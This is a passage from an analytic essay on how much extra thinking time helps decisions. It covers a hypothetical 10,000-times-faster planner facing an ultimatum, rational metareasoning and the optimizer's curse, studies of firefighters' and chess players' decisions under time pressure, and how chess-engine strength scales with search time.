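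The number of steps is also a poor measure of a plan's quality, because being right about the next move may matter more than forecasting the sixth in detail. The model covers only the plan made at the start. Once the opponent responds, the planner can discard every line that assumed a different response and use the remaining hours to look further along the actual one.

### A fast mind and a large staff

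Another limitation of the branching model is that it gives no credit for serial thinking. Ten thousand people working for the same 24 hours would also have 240,000 hours. They could divide the lines among themselves and, in the model, see exactly as far ahead as the fast planner. So could a staff of 1,000 with six weeks' notice, working 40 hours a week. Governments can afford staffs of that size, so with enough warning they could match the planner's total amount of thought.

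In six weeks, though, each member of the staff has only 240 hours for any one train of thought, while the fast planner has 240,000. Suppose that after 3,000 hours the planner realises that the opponent's fuel will run out in two days. It can drop every plan that assumes a longer campaign and use the discovery for the remaining 237,000 hours. On the staff, whoever noticed the problem would have to recognise its importance, persuade a superior and wait while hundreds of colleagues revised their work. If a report that overturns the main assumption arrives four hours before the deadline, the planner still has 40,000 hours to start again.

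Governments spend much of their time on coordination. In Vienna in 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave Kennedy a diplomatic note. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, Kennedy said that it took many weeks to get an answer through the State Department and agree on it with the British, French and Germans. A fast mind could draft the answer in seconds and anticipate most of the objections. It could not make the allies agree sooner, but a planner acting for a single government, or for itself, might not need their agreement.

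A single mind can also keep a secret more easily than a large staff can. Kennedy estimated that 100 or 150 people knew, in one way or another, what went on in his National Security Council, and he accepted that some of them would talk. A staff of 1,000 preparing for six weeks would be hard to hide, and an opponent who noticed could start preparing too.

A staff has an advantage over a single fast mind because its members are different people. Kennedy's Secretary of Defense advised him on military capacity, and his Secretary of State on the attitudes of allies. A fast mind could learn both subjects, but it might not notice its own mistakes. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* warns that researchers cut off from outside criticism can easily waste months on a wrong approach, and that working in a group doesn't always prevent this. It suggests that a permanent connection to the outside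 world reduces the problem for a software mind. At 10,000 times human speed, though, the planner would experience a wait of more than a year if an outside expert took an hour to answer a question.

Groups can also be confidently wrong. Kennedy recalled that the government advisers he consulted before the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba had been unanimous, "and the advice was wrong". A fast planner could try to avoid this by spending part of its time arguing against its own conclusions, or by running copies of itself that start from different assumptions, though the copies would still share its blind spots.

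With six weeks' notice, a staff has time to think, and meanwhile diplomats can sound out the other side, commanders can move ships, and new intelligence keeps arriving. A fast planner can do the same amount of thinking within a day, but with only one day's new intelligence.

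## When does further thinking stop paying?

The fast planner facing an ultimatum could use all 240,000 of its hours because nothing happened before the deadline. In most conflict decisions, though, the other side may move troops, win over allies or strike first while the planner thinks, so each hour of thought carries a risk. Rational metareasoning is the theory of how long to think when thinking improves a decision but also has a downside.

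Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) trace the history of this idea in *Selecting Computations*. In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out what information is worth to someone about to make a decision. Two years later J. E. Matheson applied the same reasoning to calculations, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control how a chess program searches. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" to describe an agent that makes the best use of its thinking before it acts. Eric Horvitz and others took up the idea in the 1980s, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formalized it in work that included "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991).

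### The value of computation

The central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it, following Russell and Wefald, as the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the cost of the thinking. For a single further step of thought, it is:

value of computation = E[value of the best option after the step] − value of the best option now − cost of the step

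E[…] is the average over everything the step might reveal. An ideal planner keeps thinking as long as some step or series of steps has positive value, then takes whichever option looks best.

Liu (1999), summarizing a chapter by Russell and Wefald, says computation is pointless when the delay does more harm than the thinking does good, or when the thinking can't make any difference. For example, a government that is certain to reject an ultimatum gains nothing by estimating more precisely how bad the terms are, even if the estimate takes no time.

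Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of steps an ideal planner spends thinking can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. The value of perfect information is how much better the planner would do, on average, if someone told it what every option was worth. If that is $100 million and each hour of delay costs $1 million, the planner should think for no more than 100 hours on average. It may occasionally be right to think for much longer, because the evidence for and against an option can keep cancelling out. The planner is then as undecided as when it started, and the money it has already spent is no reason to stop.

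### Deciding how to think

Finding the best way to think also takes thought, which raises the question of how long to spend finding it. This is called the regress problem. Finding the exact best way to think is at least as hard as solving the original problem, and *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies therefore settle for approximate solutions.

The usual shortcut for deciding when to stop thinking is to judge each step of thought as if it were the last one before acting. This takes little computation, but it tends to end the thinking too early. Suppose a planner has a safe plan worth 10 and a bold one worth 100 if three assumptions all hold, and −100 if any of them fails. Each assumption independently has an even chance of being true, so the bold plan is worth −75 on average. Each check reduces the planner's final payoff by 1. If the first assumption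 checks out, the bold plan is still worth only −50 on average, so the planner would still choose the safe one. No single check can change the decision, so a planner using the shortcut makes none. But a planner willing to make all three checks, and to give up at the first failure, has a one in eight chance of gaining 90 over the safe plan. That chance is worth 11.25 on average, while the checks reduce the payoff by an average of 1.75.

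Russell and Wefald acknowledged in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". Even so, their program for the board game Othello, which relied on that assumption, soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

The shortcut matters more for a fast mind, because speed gives it time for long chains of thought. Hay and colleagues simulated choices among 25 options and progressively lowered the penalty for each step of thought. The short-sighted rule's results stopped improving because it soon reached a point where no single step could change the choice. A rule that considered any number of further steps, provided they all concerned the same option, did significantly better.

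They also tested a rule of this kind in Go on a small 9×9 board. It chose which moves to simulate, stopped when further simulations were worth too little, and saved the unused ones for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of games against the same program without the rule. The advantage was largest when the program had a moderate number of simulations per move. Saved simulations help little when a program already has plenty, so a very fast mind may have less need to budget its time carefully.

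### Choosing between two options

A worked example shows how quickly further thinking can lose its value. A government can accept an opponent's terms, which are worth 0, or reject them. Rejecting is worth 0 on average, but its true value is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1, so it lies between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. Without any thought, either choice is worth 0 on average. A government that knew the true value would reject the terms only when rejecting was worth more than 0. Half the time it would gain nothing, and the other half it would gain 0.798 on average, so perfect knowledge is worth 0.399.

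Now suppose that n hours of thought give an estimate of the true value with an error variance of 1/n, much as a larger sample gives a more accurate opinion poll. The expected gain is then:

gain = 0.399 × √(n/(n+1))

The gain from thinking is 0.28 after one hour, 0.38 after ten and 0.397 after a hundred. The first hour provides 71 percent of the maximum possible gain, and all the hours after the hundredth provide half a percent.

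If each hour of delay costs an amount c, the best number of hours is roughly √(0.2/c). Someone who thinks 10,000 times faster pays 10,000 times less for each hour of thought, but should think only about 100 times longer. With a cost of 0.002 for each hour of delay, the figures are:

| | Person | Mind 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount of thought | 9.2 hours | 998 hours |
| Calendar time taken | 9.2 hours | 6 minutes |
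| Expected gain from the choice | 0.3790 | 0.3987 |
| Cost of the delay | 0.0185 | 0.0002 |
| Net gain | 0.3605 | 0.3985 |

The fast mind does about 100 times as much thinking as the person and still acts about 100 times sooner. About half of its extra net gain comes from choosing better and half from the shorter delay. Its net gain is only 11 percent higher than the person's, because the person was already close to the maximum possible gain.

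The factor of 100 depends on how quickly thought reduces error. If the error variance fell only as 1/√n, the fast mind should think about 460 times longer. The factor also depends on delay being the main drawback of further thought. If the main drawback is the computing bill, speed gives no reason to think longer, and at current prices, where faster service costs more per token, it gives a reason to think less. In a war, delay would probably matter far more than the bill. Higher stakes justify more thought by the same square-root rule, so a decision 10,000 times as important also deserves about 100 times as much thinking.

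The size of the benefit depends most on how hard the problem is. In the example, one hour of thought was enough to learn a lot, so with 24 hours to spare, a person would gain 0.391 and the fast mind 0.399, a difference of 2 percent. If learning as much took 1,000 hours of thought instead, the person would gain only 0.061 in those 24 hours, while the fast mind, with 240,000 hours of thought, would gain 0.398, or 6.5 times as much.

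A day with 1,000 easy decisions has the same effect. A person working alone could give each one less than a minute and a half, and would gain 0.061 on each. A government could hand the decisions to 1,000 officials, one decision each, and they would each have the full day and gain 0.391. It would have more trouble dividing up a single hard problem, for the reasons that apply to any large staff.

### When thought can't settle the question

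The model so far assumes that enough thought would reveal exactly what rejecting the terms is worth. In a real crisis, some of the uncertainty concerns things that no amount of thinking can reveal, such as an order the opponent hasn't yet given. If thought can resolve only a share of the variance, the ceiling on the gain falls to:

ceiling = 0.399 × √(share that thought can resolve)

When thought can resolve a quarter of the variance, the ceiling is halved:

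| Hours of thought | Gain if thought can resolve everything | Gain if it can resolve a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.380 | 0.169 |
| 100 | 0.397 | 0.196 |
| No limit | 0.399 | 0.199 |

Suppose one intelligence report would settle the other three-quarters. A person who has the report and thinks for one hour can expect to gain 0.357, compared with 0.199 for a mind with unlimited time but no report. In this case, speed can't make up for the missing information, and a side with a fast mind would do better to put its effort into getting the report.

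### Looking for new options

Both versions of the model take the options as given. A planner can also spend its time thinking of new ones, and this kind of thinking runs out of value much more slowly. Suppose that plans vary in quality according to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the planner produces them at random and always recognises the best. The best of ten plans will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. More plans give:

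| Plans considered | Standard deviations above average | Same result on an IQ scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 158 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 166 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 173 |

The last column gives the results on an IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, but the total never reaches a ceiling.

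Speed therefore helps more here than in the choice between two options. If a person produces one plan an hour and each hour of delay again reduces the result by 0.002, the best point to stop is after about 170 plans, or a week of thinking around the clock. For a mind 10,000 times faster, it is after about a million plans, which take four days. The faster mind uses most of its extra speed to think more and the rest to act sooner. After subtracting the loss from delay, its expected result is 4.7, almost double the person's 2.4.

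The model has no ceiling on plan quality because it uses a bell curve, which always allows for a slightly better plan, but real situations may have a best plan. There are only so many ways to blockade a country with three ports, for example, and a planner that has found the best one can stop. The model could also understate the value of speed, because it treats every plan as a new random draw. A planner that keeps improving its best plan so far may progress faster, or it may get stuck on variations of a mediocre idea.

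### The optimizer's curse

A planner can only estimate how good each plan is, and the plan with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because of an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this problem the optimizer's curse. In their example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates of their value are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

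*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the estimate for the option that looks best is, on average, at least as high as its true value. That option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that really is best, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option, which is zero on average.

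The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is easier to identify. If the three options are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the right one 73 percent of the time. The 2006 paper put the expected disappointment in this case at 0.22, but a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure to 0.54. If the options are three standard deviations apart, the planner is right 98 percent of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

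A fast planner is especially prone to overrating the plan it chooses, because it can consider so many. If the errors in its estimates vary as much as the plans' true values do, the best-looking plan out of a million will appear to be 6.9 standard deviations above average but will really be about 3.4 above. A planner that could judge plans perfectly would do about as well choosing from only 2,000. If the opponent offers a settlement worth 4 on the same scale, a planner that trusts its estimate will reject the offer and end up with a plan worth about 3.4.

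Spending more time on each plan reduces the errors but leaves time for fewer plans. With the same assumptions as before, the planner could divide its 240,000 hours in several ways:

| Plans considered | Hours on each | Expected true quality of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 24,000 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 2,400 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 240 | 1,000 | 2.8 |

The best of these is ten hours on each of 24,000 plans. A person with 24 hours could expect about 1.4 by spending an hour on each of 24 plans. On these assumptions, a speedup of 10,000 makes the chosen plan 2.8 times as far above average. The planner could do better by looking quickly at every plan and then checking only the promising ones. A commenter on the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends this, and also suggests trying hardest to find fault with whichever option looks best.

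Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with the planner's prior belief. This lowers high estimates, especially the least reliable ones. In the settlement example, it would cut the estimate from 6.9 to 3.4, and the planner would accept the offer. It can also change the ranking of the options. Another commenter on the post imagines ten boxes of gold coins labeled with rough counts. One box is labeled 50, which is accurate to within one coin. The other nine labels may be off by as many as 19 coins, and the highest of them is 60. The box labeled 60 is a bad choice because the highest of nine unreliable counts is probably too high. In this example, all nine boxes held 45 coins.

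To make this correction, the planner needs to know how good plans usually are and how large its errors tend to be. Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from, which is a serious difficulty in a crisis without close precedents. He suggests deciding what result would be good enough and then choosing the option that would still achieve it if the estimates were badly wrong. Suppose a government needs a result of at least 2. A plan estimated at 6, with a typical error of 4, falls short if the estimate is too high by more than one typical error. A plan estimated at 4, with a typical error of 1, still reaches 2 if the estimate is too high by two typical errors, so the government should prefer it.

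One reader of the online post hoped that a superintelligence would suffer less from the curse than people do, while another expected the problem to be just as serious because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it. Extra time helps with errors from hasty calculation, but not with a false assumption that all the estimates share.

### Do people think for the right length of time?

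Chess is a good place to test the theory on people because computers can estimate the value of extra thought in any position. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.49 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose a move after searching one move deep and again after searching fifteen deep. They measured the benefit of thinking as how much the move from the deeper search improved the player's chance of winning compared with the move from the shallower one.

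Players thought longer in positions where further thinking helped more, and they did so in all eleven time limits studied. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when deeper search would raise their winning chances by 40 percentage points than when it would add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about two-thirds of a second. The link was modestly stronger among better players. It was fairly weak overall, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 within games, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

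A player can't know exactly what further thought will reveal before doing it, so the researchers made a second measure, which estimated the benefit a player could expect when several moves looked close. It predicted thinking times better than the first. Players took longer over uncertain positions even when the deeper search confirmed the move that first looked best. The theory predicts this too, since a check can be worth making even if it changes nothing.

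Russek and colleagues also measured how much using time reduced a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players in similar positions won with more or less time on their clocks. The reduction grew faster than the time spent, and was larger for players with little time left. An ideal player would therefore move faster and faster as the clock ran down. Real players responded less strongly to the clock. They were slowest in the middle of the game and faster at both ends, perhaps because they had prepared their opening moves. They seem to judge reasonably well, but not optimally, when thinking is worthwhile.

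Because players choose how long to think, their thinking times can be a misleading measure of what thinking is worth. Silicon Canals reported on another chess study, in which players with a larger total time allowance tended to make better moves, but within a game, the moves they spent longest on tended to be worse. Players move quickly when a good move is obvious and slow down when they are in trouble, so their longest thinks tend to come in the hardest positions.

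## How much do human experts gain from more time to decide?

Chess players choose how long to spend on each move, so better evidence about the value of time comes from cases where something else sets the limit, such as fires, which set very strict ones. Gary Klein began interviewing firefighters in the mid-1980s and helped to found naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make real decisions at work, often in a hurry. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first fire chief he spoke to warned him that the interview would be short because "I don't make decisions." The chief believed he only followed protocol.

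### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire commanders who had an average of 23 years' experience. The commanders described 32 difficult incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 moments when a commander could have acted differently. Commanders made 78 percent of these decisions in under a minute. In more than 80 percent, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. They compared options in less than 12 percent. The researchers had expected commanders under pressure to compare options, but only two at a time.

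From these interviews, Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows what to aim for, which signs to watch and what to expect next.
2. The usual response to that type of situation comes to mind first.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying it out, looking for anything that could go wrong.
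4. If it seems workable, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, or drops it and tries the next most typical response.

In one case, a commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped off a highway overpass and was dangling from the supports of a sign. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and realised this would endanger her and his crew. A second kind of strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He settled on a belt less than a minute after arriving, without ever comparing two options.

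But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. With a few more minutes, he might have thought of the rope or noticed the problem with the belt. But firefighters no longer thought of rope as rescue equipment, so it might not have occurred to him at all. In experiments, chess experts who had spotted a familiar five-move checkmate similarly failed to find an unfamiliar three-move one.

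Recognition can also warn a commander that something is wrong. Another commander took his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became intensely hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally would.

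Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders make decisions but didn't measure whether those decisions were good, so the interviews can't show how much better the commanders would have done with another hour. The interviews also relied on the commanders' memories, and the researchers offered their model as a hypothesis to test.

One of the fires shows what can happen when experienced people have plenty of time but their experience doesn't fit the problem. In midwinter, a tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and the oil caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, but none of their firefighters had seen anything like it. The fire took a week to contain.

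| How commanders decided | Other incidents | Pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar situation | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Compared options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Worked out a new response | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |

Commanders at the pumping station compared options about five times as often as commanders elsewhere. Inexperience may not be the only reason, since they also had hours for some decisions and made many decisions in groups. The extra time did not help much at first. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, then took a third day off just to plan. They succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and immediately saw what to do.

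### What chess players lose when they hurry

Researchers can use chess to measure how much experts gain from extra time, which they could not do with the fire interviews, because the same experts play at very different speeds. In a classical game, top players average about three minutes a move. In rapid chess they have less than 30 seconds a move, and in blitz each player often has five minutes for the whole game. Players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A rating above 2000 usually marks an expert, and most grandmasters are at about 2500 or higher.

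Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Beth Crandall ran an early test in 1988. Three masters and three much weaker club players played both blitz and regular chess games. An expert judge rated the moves on a five-point scale without knowing who had made them or at what speed. The ratings did not differ between blitz and regular play. Vidulich and Tsang point out in *Expert Performance and Time Pressure* (2016) that a study of six players could easily miss a real difference. Fernand Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003) that critics also objected that the ratings failed to separate the masters from the club players even at normal speed.

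Two later studies also seemed to show that experts need little time. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, with much less time per move. They judged that he played only slightly below his usual level, but the drop was about 100 rating points, enough to take him from first in the world to about tenth.

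*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ratings, although blitz gave them less than 5 percent of the normal time. This correlation of 0.9 shows only that the best players at normal speed are usually also the best at blitz. The correlation would be perfect even if every player became much worse in blitz, as long as they all declined by the same amount. Blitz also doesn't remove slow thinking altogether. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues that players still calculate in fast games, and that better players calculate more accurately.

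*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) found that the difference between two players' ratings predicted the result less well as the time limit got tighter, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. Strong players therefore seem to need slow thinking at least as much as weaker players do. If they depended mainly on recognition, a tighter time limit should hurt them less than it hurts weaker players, and they should win more reliably.

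Counting mistakes shows more clearly how much extra time helps. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count blunders by 23 grandmasters, where a blunder was a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best available. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games. At 40 moves a game, that is about one blunder every five classical games or every three and a half rapid games.

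Chabris and Hearst considered the difference substantial. Gobet replied that a 36 percent increase in blunders was small for players who had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time, and that it could support the view that they rely mostly on recognition. He added that counting blunders is a crude measure, because an accumulation of smaller errors often decides top games.

Vidulich and Tsang compared 13 grandmasters' games against the same opponents in a regular tournament and a blitz tournament, both held in Wijk aan Zee, Netherlands, in 1999. They included smaller errors by using a chess program to measure how far each move fell short of the best one. The average loss rose from 0.18 pawns a move at normal speed to 0.41 in blitz, and all 13 players did worse. Kasparov lost more per move in blitz than ten of the other twelve grandmasters did at normal speed. Some of the increase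 could come from blitz games reaching messier positions, but a difference this large and consistent is hard to reconcile with the 1988 result.

### Easy and hard positions

These studies mostly show the harm from having less time, and the benefit of having more could be smaller. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study of how often chess players make mistakes. The difficulty of the position mattered most. When a position had five possible moves, one more losing move raised the error rate about as much as a 600-point drop in the player's rating. Time made almost no difference unless players had less than ten seconds for a move.

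Ten seconds can't be enough for every kind of position, because the grandmasters in Chabris and Hearst's study still gained from three minutes instead of 30 seconds. The ten-second result comes from endgames with so few pieces that computers have solved them. Players may quickly recognise the right move in many of these endgames and be unable to work it out in others however long they think.

According to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012), Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave expert chess players complex positions and varied how long they could think before choosing a move. Extra thought improved the choices of both experts and weaker players, and helped the experts most on hard problems. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) got a different result. They asked players for a quick choice, then for other candidate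 moves, and finally for the best one. Players just below expert level improved on their first choice, but masters did not, possibly because their first choices already left little room for improvement.

Larger collections of games also suggest that experts benefit from time. Silicon Canals mentions a study of about 200 million online moves in which extra time improved play, and sometimes helped masters more than less experienced players. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) covers about 215,000 moves by professionals and reports that the moves players thought about longest tended to be worse. This held after the researchers allowed for the complexity of the position and the time left on the clock, but it isn't evidence against extra time, because the players chose how long to think.

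Together, the chess studies suggest that even the best players in the world gain moderately from extra minutes. The gain is probably largest when the position is hard enough that the player's first idea is often wrong, but not so hard that the player can't make progress.

### When can experts trust their intuition?

An expert whose first idea is usually right has less to gain from thinking longer, so it matters where such intuitions come from. Klein spent years on this question with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts the view of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon that intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of information in memory, and that information provides the answer.

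For intuition to be trustworthy, Kahneman and Klein argue, two conditions have to hold:

- **A regular environment.** There must be stable links between the signs a person can observe and what happens next, or between those signs and the results of possible actions. The links can be matters of probability, as they are in poker.
- **A good opportunity to learn.** The person needs long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

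Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, since there are usually signs that a building is about to collapse, and commanders soon find out if they were wrong. The stock market doesn't meet the first, because traders quickly act on any reliable public sign that a share will rise, until the sign is no longer useful. Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, a doctor was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

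Kahneman and Klein mention warfare and poker as activities with reliable patterns but a lot of uncertainty, where better moves improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. They consider long-term political events essentially unpredictable, and cite Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts, in which experienced specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Their brief remark about warfare seems too broad. A platoon leader can practise ambushes many times in exercises and learn within minutes what went wrong. A head of government may face one or two serious crises in a career, and may never learn whether a different reply would have worked better. Nobody has repeated experience of managing a nuclear war. War and politics therefore meet the conditions only in some tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven ability "fractionated expertise", and warn that experts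 often don't notice when they have moved from a task they are good at to one they aren't.

A commander who has seen many similar battles may need only enough time to check their first idea. A leader in an unfamiliar crisis has more reason to slow down and compare options, but extra thought could also make a bad judgement feel more certain. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, even when the information is poor. With enough time, a planner could build a very consistent account of an enemy's intentions from a few unreliable reports.

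### From minutes to years

These studies cover seconds, minutes and occasionally days, while a fast mind might have years. Chabris and Hearst's players made about 27 percent fewer blunders with roughly six times as long to think. If each further sixfold increase had the same effect, giving players 10,000 times as long as in a classical game, or three weeks of continuous thought per move, would reduce their blunders from five per 1,000 moves to about one. The data don't show that the trend would continue that far.

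A person with three weeks for a decision could also study the opponent's earlier games, write out long lines of play and ask stronger players for advice. Gobet argues that people, unlike computers, can't make up for missing knowledge by searching further, because there are too many possibilities and people can't keep enough of them in mind. Notes and weeks of work would ease the memory problem but wouldn't reduce the number of possibilities. The chess results may therefore underestimate what a person could do with much more time.

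Long stretches of time also make formal decision methods practical. Klein and colleagues cite two experiments in which people trained in such methods did better when they had enough time, but not under pressure. With even more time, a planner could gather records of past cases and work out a statistical rule. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 comparisons between expert judgement and such rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules were more accurate than the experts in 63, about equal in 65, and less accurate in 8. But building such a rule requires many similar cases, and records of nuclear crises are scarce.

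A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would rarely have to choose between recognition and analysis. In the minute the commander had at the overpass, it could do almost a week of thinking. It could list everything on the fire engine, including the rope, and imagine several uses for each item. It might also work out that a ladder belt would be too big, provided it knew how such belts fit. The commander's years of experience gave him a good first idea in seconds, but a fast mind with the same knowledge would have time to recover from a bad one.

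The fast mind would still have to acquire that knowledge. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice. At 10,000 times human speed, a mind could complete those hours in one hour of calendar time, because it could play against itself and use the rules to determine who had won. It couldn't gain 23 years' experience of firefighting in the same way, because real fires wouldn't burn any faster. Practice on imaginary fires would help only to the extent that its model of fire was accurate.

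Reading about other people's experience would fill part of the gap, but experts often know things that nobody has written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first, the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a fast mind that had studied only the published research might have reached the wrong answer. The researchers turned their findings into a training programme for new nurses, which a fast mind could have studied in moments, but only after somebody had done the interviews.

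## How much does thinking time add in games with known rules?

Board games suit a fast mind better than firefighting does, because it can practise them just by thinking. The rules determine exactly what each move does, so a program that plays out moves in memory reaches the same position it would on a real board. Researchers can also vary a program's thinking time freely and repeat the match thousands of times, which they can't do with grandmasters.

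A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of its possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. It estimates how good the position at the end of each line is, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option at every turn, to get a value for each first move. Programmers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 lines two plies deep. With 20 options at every turn, there would be 160,000 lines four plies deep and 64 million six plies deep.

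Modern programs avoid most of this growth by pruning moves that look unpromising. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the developers of a leading chess program, lists how many positions each version examines from the starting position. Stockfish 10 examined 4.2 million positions to reach a depth of 20 plies and 135 million to reach 30, so each ply multiplied the work by about 1.4. Stockfish 17 examined 0.6 million and 6.3 million, or about 1.26 times the work per ply. A tenfold speedup therefore gives the newer program about ten more plies, although it skips so many moves that it can miss things at any depth.

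### What a doubling of time is worth in chess

Chess programs have Elo ratings, as human players do. The difference between two ratings, D, predicts the average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 20 points above their opponent should score 53 percent. The expected score rises to 64 percent with a 100-point lead and 91 percent with a 400-point lead.

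The first experiments suggested that extra search would keep adding playing strength at the same rate. In 1982 Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle, then the computer world champion, play copies of itself that searched one ply less. Each extra ply added about 246 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of 80 percent, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking between three and eight plies. Other researchers varied time or processing speed instead and found gains of 156 and 109 points per doubling. Heinz (2000) reviewed these results in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* and found that nearly all the matches were too short to show whether the gains were shrinking. Thompson's matches had only 20 games each, and Heinz thought at least 1,000 were necessary.

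Heinz then ran 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, one of the strongest programs of the time. Searching seven plies instead of six added 169 rating points, but searching twelve instead of eleven added only 84. The deeper-searching copy lost about one game in nine at most depths. As both copies searched deeper, its share of wins fell from 55 to 36 percent, and draws rose from 36 to 52 percent.

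Later programs show the same decline. In 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* tested eleven programs against copies of themselves with twice as long to think. Three of them show the range:

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 |
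| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 |

Doubling the thinking time gave Fruit an expected score of about two-thirds at every speed, but gave Stockfish 14 only 55 percent at the first doubling and 53 percent at the last. The 16-second version of Stockfish 14 played only 1,000 games across four matches, so the difference between 15 and 24 points is probably chance. Newer versions seem to gain even less. On a rating list from March 2026, Stockfish 18 was rated only 10 points higher on four processor cores than on two, with about nine games in ten drawn.

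A single program can show most of this curve if it is tested with a wide enough range of search budgets. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network that suggests moves and judges positions, then tested it with different numbers of searches, each of which follows one line of play to a new position. The program rated 1,658 when it played the network's first choice without searching. With 100 searches a move it rated 2,456, and three further tenfold increases raised its rating to 2,925, 3,114 and 3,251. The last tenfold increase added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. Even the largest budget took no more than an estimated five seconds a move, so a program can go from the level of a club player to well beyond any human, and far into diminishing returns, in less time than a person takes to read the position.

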